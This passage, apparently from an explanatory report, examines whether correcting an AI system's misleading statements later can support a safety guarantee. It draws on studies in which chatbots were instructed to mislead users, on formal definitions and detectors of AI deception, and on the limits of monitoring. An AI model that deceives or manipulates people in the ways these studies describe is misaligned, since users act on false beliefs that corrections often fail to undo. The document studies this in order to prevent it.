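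Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed people for longer, but studied help from an AI rather than deception by one. Over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and then judged new items alone. The conversations improved accuracy on the items they discussed by an average of 21 percentage points. On the new items, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, mainly because people missed more of the fakes. The study had no control group without the chatbot, so fatigue or harder items could account for some of the decline. Still, participants showed no sign of having learned to spot new fakes on their own.

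## Safety guarantees that rely on later correction

A developer who wants to guarantee that an AI system won't harm people by misleading them can try to show either that it almost never misleads anyone, or that its misleading statements do little lasting damage because somebody will correct them. The second argument requires corrections to work better than they did in most of the experiments with chatbots and deepfakes, though it is attractive because nobody knows how to build a system that is never wrong.

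### Building a guarantee about people

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes how to build a safety guarantee from three parts. A *specification* states mathematically which effects of the system are acceptable. A *world model* predicts the effects of the system's outputs. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

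For a chatbot, the world model has to include the people who read the chatbot's answers. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a patient that two drugs are safe to take together. The model has to predict whether the patient will believe this, what else they will conclude from it, and whether they will take the drugs. The specification limits how much the statement may change each of these.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard, because whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but checking this would take a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs. Dalrymple and colleagues also doubt that anyone can build a model of human behavior that is both accurate and understandable, so they suggest listing a range of ways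 people might behave and checking the specification against each one.

A specification could also forbid deception rather than harm. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Everitt and colleagues) formally defines deception, and *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) turns that definition into an automatic check. Under the definition, a system deceives someone about a claim if it intentionally causes their decision, they falsely believe the claim, and the system does not believe it. Someone believes a claim if they act as they would after seeing that it was true, and would act differently after seeing that it was false.

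In one test game, a player is strong nine times out of ten, and an opponent wants to attack only if the player is weak. A weak player would rather retreat, but can avoid an attack by standing firm and looking strong. The algorithm checks every possible setting of the game and rejects any strategy that deceives the opponent. The game has only one time step, so the opponent never gets a correction.

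Under this definition, deception has already happened once the opponent holds back because of a false belief, and a later correction can't make up for it. The definition also leaves out honest mistakes, which can mislead people just as badly. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) instead defines deception by its effects on the receiver's beliefs and actions, and includes time as an element, which makes it easier to describe what happens after a correction. Later correction can help a system meet a specification only if the specification concerns lasting effects.

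### The reversibility assumption

Research on the side effects of AI systems often distinguishes reversible changes from irreversible ones. For example, a robot can put back a vase it has moved but can't restore one it has broken. It is less clear whether a false belief is reversible.

A safety argument might assume, perhaps without anyone noticing, that people recover from misleading statements once someone corrects them, although no published guarantee appears to include this assumption explicitly. For example, a developer might argue that a user misled by the system suffers no lasting harm because the developer finds out and sends a correction.

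Some published policies use similar reasoning. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) sorts research on deceptive AI into four risk levels, modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. It scores each project on five dimensions, including whether people could undo the harm, and the worst score sets the level. Deception that researchers reveal immediately can qualify for the lowest level, while irreversible harm puts a project at the highest.

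For example, they give the lowest score to a game in which an AI agent hides which side it is on, because the game resets after each round. But a human player's beliefs may not reset. In the suicide-note experiment, false scores kept influencing students' self-ratings after the debriefing.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for the dangerous capabilities that the company tracks most closely. One is that the severe harms would be immediate or could not feasibly be remedied, which excludes harms that build up slowly and can be remedied. An earlier version covered persuasion, but the 2025 version lists it neither as a tracked capability nor as one that needs more research.

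Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research organization RAND Europe, who suggested that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader issue for society and regulators. The change doesn't prove that OpenAI considers the effects of persuasion reversible, because persuasion may have failed to meet a different criterion.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written later to meet Californian and European rules, does cover "harmful manipulation," such as election interference. The company describes its approach as exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may address these risks better than testing beforehand. Monitoring can stop a system from misleading more people, but it helps those already misled only to the extent that corrections can undo their false beliefs.

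Testing the assumption requires a precise statement of it. Let m be a misleading statement and c its correction. Let X be a belief on a 100-point scale, an answer to an inference question, or the probability of making a particular choice. The assumption is that for at least a share 1 − δ of a stated population, at every time t in a stated period:

|Xₜ(with m and c) − Xₜ(without m)| ≤ ε

The second term is what the same person would have believed, inferred or chosen if the system had never made the statement. The tolerance ε is the largest difference the specification allows, and δ is the share of people for whom the difference may exceed ε. Beliefs, inferences and choices each need their own ε because they have different scales.

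The period the guarantee covers can begin at the correction for beliefs and inferences, but it has to begin at the misleading statement for choices. Otherwise, the guarantee would not cover a patient who took the drugs an hour before the correction.

The limit also has to apply to individuals, because an average can hide errors in opposite directions, as it did in the urn experiment. This makes the assumption hard to test, since nobody can observe the same person with and without the statement. Comparing randomly assigned groups shows the average difference but not how far each person moved.

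A correction that adds new facts, as the corrective conversations about conspiracy theories did, can also break the rule without harming anyone. To avoid counting this as harm, the specification could compare people who received the misleading statement and the correction with people who received the same facts but not the misleading statement.

### What has to go right

A correction protects someone fully only if all of these conditions hold:

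1. Someone notices the error.
2. Someone issues a correction.
3. The correction reaches the person.
4. The person believes it.
5. It removes the statement's influence on what they believe and infer.
6. It arrives before they make a decision based on the error.

If each condition holds 90 percent of the time when the previous ones do, all six hold only 53 percent of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). Most experiments on continued influence test only whether people believe a correction and whether it removes the error's influence. The experimenter already knows about the error, writes the correction and shows it to the participant.

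### Errors that users don't notice

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026) tested whether people learn to distrust an unreliable AI. Students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right for some students and always wrong for others. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's original answer.

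Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others received no feedback. The table shows how many adopted the assistant's answer in the last conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, students trusted an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row about as much as one that had always been right. The gap between 38 and 48 percent in the third experiment could easily be due to chance. That experiment is the best evidence that feedback matters, because the researchers assigned feedback at random. It was also a harder test for the assistant, which had to talk students out of a correct answer they felt very sure about, while the last question in the other two experiments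 was one they felt unsure about.

Students without feedback had some sense of when the assistant was wrong. In the second experiment, they thought the assistant that was always right made fewer mistakes, but this didn't affect how much they relied on it in the last conversation. Students also caught some errors on questions they felt confident about. In the first conversations of the first two experiments, when the assistant disagreed with a student, it persuaded the student 84 percent of the time if it was right and 57 percent if it was wrong.

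The study may overstate the problem for facts that are easy to look up, because the researchers told students not to use outside sources. But people often ask an AI about things they don't know, and may see no reason to check. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback on financial, dietary or career advice may come long after someone has acted on it. Even then, it may be unclear whether the advice was to blame. Feedback on many historical or personal questions never comes.

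Students who realized that the assistant was unreliable couldn't tell why. In the first experiment, they rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations for its wrong answers, although the researchers had instructed it to mislead them. This matters for corrections because a developer might fix only one answer if it was reported as an honest mistake, while deception would be a reason to check everything else the system had told the user.

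Sometimes there may be no false statement to correct. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, an expanded version of their conspiracy study, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that when the chatbot was told to argue accurately, only 5.9 percent of its claims in favor of conspiracy theories were clearly false, but it still strengthened belief in them. A monitor that checks claims one at a time could miss most of what made these conversations misleading.

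### Errors that come back

An error can also spread to people who never used the system that made it, especially when other AI systems use that system's output as a source. *When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) simulated this with four language models and twelve facts, such as where NASA held a briefing. Over five rounds, the models wrote short articles from a mix of accurate and inaccurate sources. From the third round, some writers' sources included articles from the previous round, while others received outside material instead.

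By the last round, the complete false claim appeared in 92 of 96 articles when earlier articles were reused as sources, and in 85 of 96 when they were not. But fewer articles endorsed the claim when earlier articles were reused, 14 rather than 22. The models often reported it as something other people had said. An article might say that most community posts placed the NASA briefing in Houston, without saying the posts were right. Such an article would pass a test for false assertions but still give the next writer the wrong city.

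Liu then tried replacing the false details in returned articles with vague wording, such as "in one location" instead of "in Houston." This made almost no difference. In one sample, the false claim appeared without an explicit rejection in 36 of 48 new articles after the edits and 35 of 48 without them. In another, it appeared in 36 of 48 either way. The result shows that removing errors from one place may achieve little while they remain available elsewhere. It doesn't show that removing errors is useless, because the writers still had other sources that contained the false details, and the edits changed fewer than half of the returned articles.

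The increase from 85 to 92 articles is small, and the effect varied considerably between facts and models. No people read the articles, so the simulation can't show whether the false claims would change anyone's beliefs. The main problem for a guarantee is that a developer who corrects the original statement may be unable to find out who has read a later article based on it.

An AI system may also misinterpret the correction. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) asked ten language models to choose the candidate with priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody had priority. They then withdrew one candidate's priority. If that candidate also had the highest score, the answer should have stayed the same. The models were right only 46.7 percent of the time in these cases, down from 100 percent before the retraction. When the answer should have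 changed, they were right 93.1 percent of the time.

These models made the opposite mistake from people who show continued influence. They dropped a conclusion that other evidence still supported, so someone who asked one of them what a retraction meant might reject something true. The models were small by current standards, and a short explanation before the answer raised their accuracy from 46.7 to 74.5 percent, so stronger systems may make this mistake less often.

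### How much influence remains

A simple formula combines how many people a correction reaches with how well it works on them. Suppose a misleading statement shifts belief by s points on average, a correction reaches a share q of the people affected, and its reversal fraction among them is f. The people it reaches keep s × (1 − f) points of the shift, while everyone else keeps all s points. The average is:

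q × s × (1 − f) + (1 − q) × s = s × (1 − q × f)

In words:

remaining effect = shift × (1 − reach × reversal fraction)

Suppose the shift is 13.7 points, the reach is 60 percent and the reversal fraction is 0.75. The remaining effect is 13.7 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.75) ≈ 7.5 points, or 55 percent of the original shift. The shift is close to the one produced by the chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories, but the reach and the reversal fraction are assumptions. In that study, the correction more than undid the shift when measured against people's own starting beliefs. A reversal fraction of 0.75 is close only to the study's lower estimate, which uses people who heard only the case against the theory as the baseline. A real estimate of the remaining effect would have to measure the shift, reach and reversal fraction for the same statement and population.

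If a correction reached 60 percent of the people exposed to the misinformation, 40 percent of the average shift in belief would remain even if the correction worked perfectly. A correction that pushed belief below the never-exposed baseline could bring the average shift closer to zero, but it would not change the beliefs of the people it never reached.

The formula also assumes that a correction is equally likely to reach people the statement affected a lot and people it affected a little. Suppose instead half the population shifts by 20 points and the other half by 7.4, so the average is still 13.7. If the correction reaches 40 percent of the first half and 80 percent of the second, overall reach is still 60 percent. But the average remaining effect rises from 7.5 to about 8.5 points, because the correction misses more of the people the statement affected most.

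Small effects can also add up over many statements. Suppose someone thinks a medicine is 30 percent likely to be dangerous, and each misleading statement about it leaves the odds 5 percent higher even after a correction. One statement raises their belief to only 31 percent, a change few experiments could detect. Twenty such statements multiply the odds by 1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65, which raises their belief to 53 percent.

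This is close to a worst case, because all twenty statements push in the same direction and the person treats each as new evidence. Errors in different directions would partly cancel out, and someone who received twenty corrections might stop trusting the source. But a tolerance for each statement doesn't limit the total effect. If the effects add, a developer would have to keep the average below 0.05 points per statement to keep the total from 100 statements below 5 points.

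Uncertainty about the world model can accumulate too. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a model whose probability of being wrong is at most p at each step. A proof based on the model then holds in the real world for n steps with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 percent, the guaranteed probability falls to about 37 percent after 100 steps.

### The verdict depends on the human model

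The same system can pass or fail the same specification depending on how the developer expects people to respond to corrections. The table compares three models of that response, using the illustrative 13.7-point shift. *Perfect deletion* means that a person discards the statement and everything they inferred from it. The Bayesian figure comes from the worked example in which people sometimes retract sound reports, and the under-reaction figure from the experiment with truth balls and noise balls.

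| Human model | Reversal fraction | Points left if the correction reaches everyone | Points left if it reaches 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect deletion | 1 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Bayesian with uncertain sources | 0.74 | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| Measured under-reaction | 0.57 | 5.9 | 9.0 |

If the correction reaches everyone, a system with a tolerance of 5 points passes under perfect deletion and the Bayesian model but fails under measured under-reaction. With a tolerance of 3 points, it passes only under perfect deletion. If the correction reaches 60 percent of people, the system fails under all three models at either tolerance.

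These reversal fractions don't apply to every statement and correction. In one small experiment with the warehouse fire, a bare retraction had a reversal fraction of only about 0.08, which would leave 12.6 of the 13.7 points even if everyone received the correction. A developer therefore needs evidence about the kinds of statements and corrections that the guarantee covers.

Under the Bayesian model, a user who can't be sure that a retraction is right can reason soundly and still partly believe the original statement, even when the developer knows it was false. The system has then left the user with a less accurate belief than they would otherwise have had. A specification that only required users to respond rationally would ignore this harm.

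If the developer follows Dalrymple and colleagues and checks a range of human behavior, the least favorable case determines the result. If the range includes people who ignore corrections entirely, all 13.7 points remain for them, and a plan to correct the statement later adds nothing to the guarantee. The developer can allow for a few such people through δ, but has to show with data that they are rare.

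### The case for relying on correction

Corrections are still worth having, partly because trying to rule out every misleading effect can make a system useless. Sahbane and colleagues also tested a method that prevents an AI player from learning to influence another player's decision. In one game, the AI player could earn points only by telling the other player something useful, so with this method it learned nothing. The method removed deception but would also stop an AI from teaching or persuading people for good reasons.

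A correction can also deal with an error that nobody predicted, and a good one may leave people better informed than before. In the expanded conspiracy study, the corrective conversation again reversed the effect of the misleading one with newer models. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested AI conversations within days of the 2024 assassination attempt on Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. The two experiments involved 472 and 1,042 Americans who held conspiratorial views about these events. The conversations reduced belief compared with reading a fact sheet or discussing something else with an AI.

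Some analyses also found lower belief in different conspiracy theories one to two months later, but others did not. These results suggest that a detailed correction can work while a story is still developing. They don't show that a correction fully removes an AI's influence, because the AI in these experiments had not misled participants first.

Misled people may also spread false claims less than their beliefs would suggest. In the newest experiment by Costello and colleagues, 1,272 people wrote mock social media posts before and after talking to an AI. The share willing to post in support of a conspiracy theory fell by about 24 percentage points when the AI argued against it, and rose by at most about 9 points, depending on the model, when the AI argued for it. People's stated intentions may differ from what they would post, but this is some reason to hope that the harm from a misleading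 conversation would often be limited to the person who had it.

For many everyday errors, correction is probably good enough. If a chatbot gives the wrong closing time for a library and the user sees the right one on the library's website before leaving home, the error does little harm because it is easy to notice, the user trusts the correction, and no decision has depended on the wrong time. The argument for relying on later correction is much weaker when advice is hard to check or quickly leads to an irreversible decision.

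### Prevention, measurement and delay

Preventing a misleading statement makes the shift in belief smaller for everyone, including people who would never see a correction. In the conspiracy experiments, instructing the chatbot to use only accurate claims reduced its effect by about two thirds, to 4.6 points. That is less than the 7.5 points left after correction in the illustrative calculation. If the same correction followed the more truthful conversation and removed the same share of the effect, about 2.5 points would remain.

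An instruction to be accurate is not enough for a strong guarantee. In the conversations where the model still argued for the theory, its effect was 64 percent as large as it was without the instruction.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against conspiracy theories even when researchers told it to support them, and people's belief fell by 14 points on average. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 usually complied, and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2's results show that a capable model can refuse requests to mislead people, but not that it will avoid honest mistakes or never mislead anyone unprompted.

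A developer can instead measure how much influence remains after correction. This requires a randomly assigned control group that never sees the misleading statement, both direct and inference questions, and follow-ups. Ruling out small effects requires many participants. If answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, estimating a difference to within 1 point with 95 percent confidence takes about 3,100 people in each of two groups. Estimating it to within 0.05 points takes about 1.2 million people per group.

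A guarantee based on an average effect, even a precise one, may not protect the people who are easiest to influence. Costello and colleagues estimated the gap between a person's belief after an AI argued for a theory and after it argued against it. The gap was 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most movable. People who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction, so the guarantee could fail for those most likely to rely on the system.

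A limit measured on one model may also not hold for a new one. Three of the newer models raised belief by more than the 12 points measured for standard GPT-4o with an earlier sample. Researchers also can't ethically test some of the most important cases, such as false medical advice that people might follow before it was corrected.

Delaying decisions gives people time to find and correct errors. A company might require a day between an AI's recommendation and a large payment, or a hospital might require a second check before an irreversible treatment. If people found half of the remaining errors each day, they would find 87.5 percent of all the errors during a three-day wait. This would prevent many harmful decisions even if the corrections left some false beliefs in place.

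Waiting helps only if someone uses the time to check. The students who received no feedback would probably have trusted the assistant just as much a day later. Delay also has drawbacks, and sometimes it is impossible. Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching off the controller of a moving self-driving car would be unsafe, so the car needs a backup that can bring it to a safe state. Similarly, a doctor treating an emergency needs another reliable source to consult before acting on the AI's advice.
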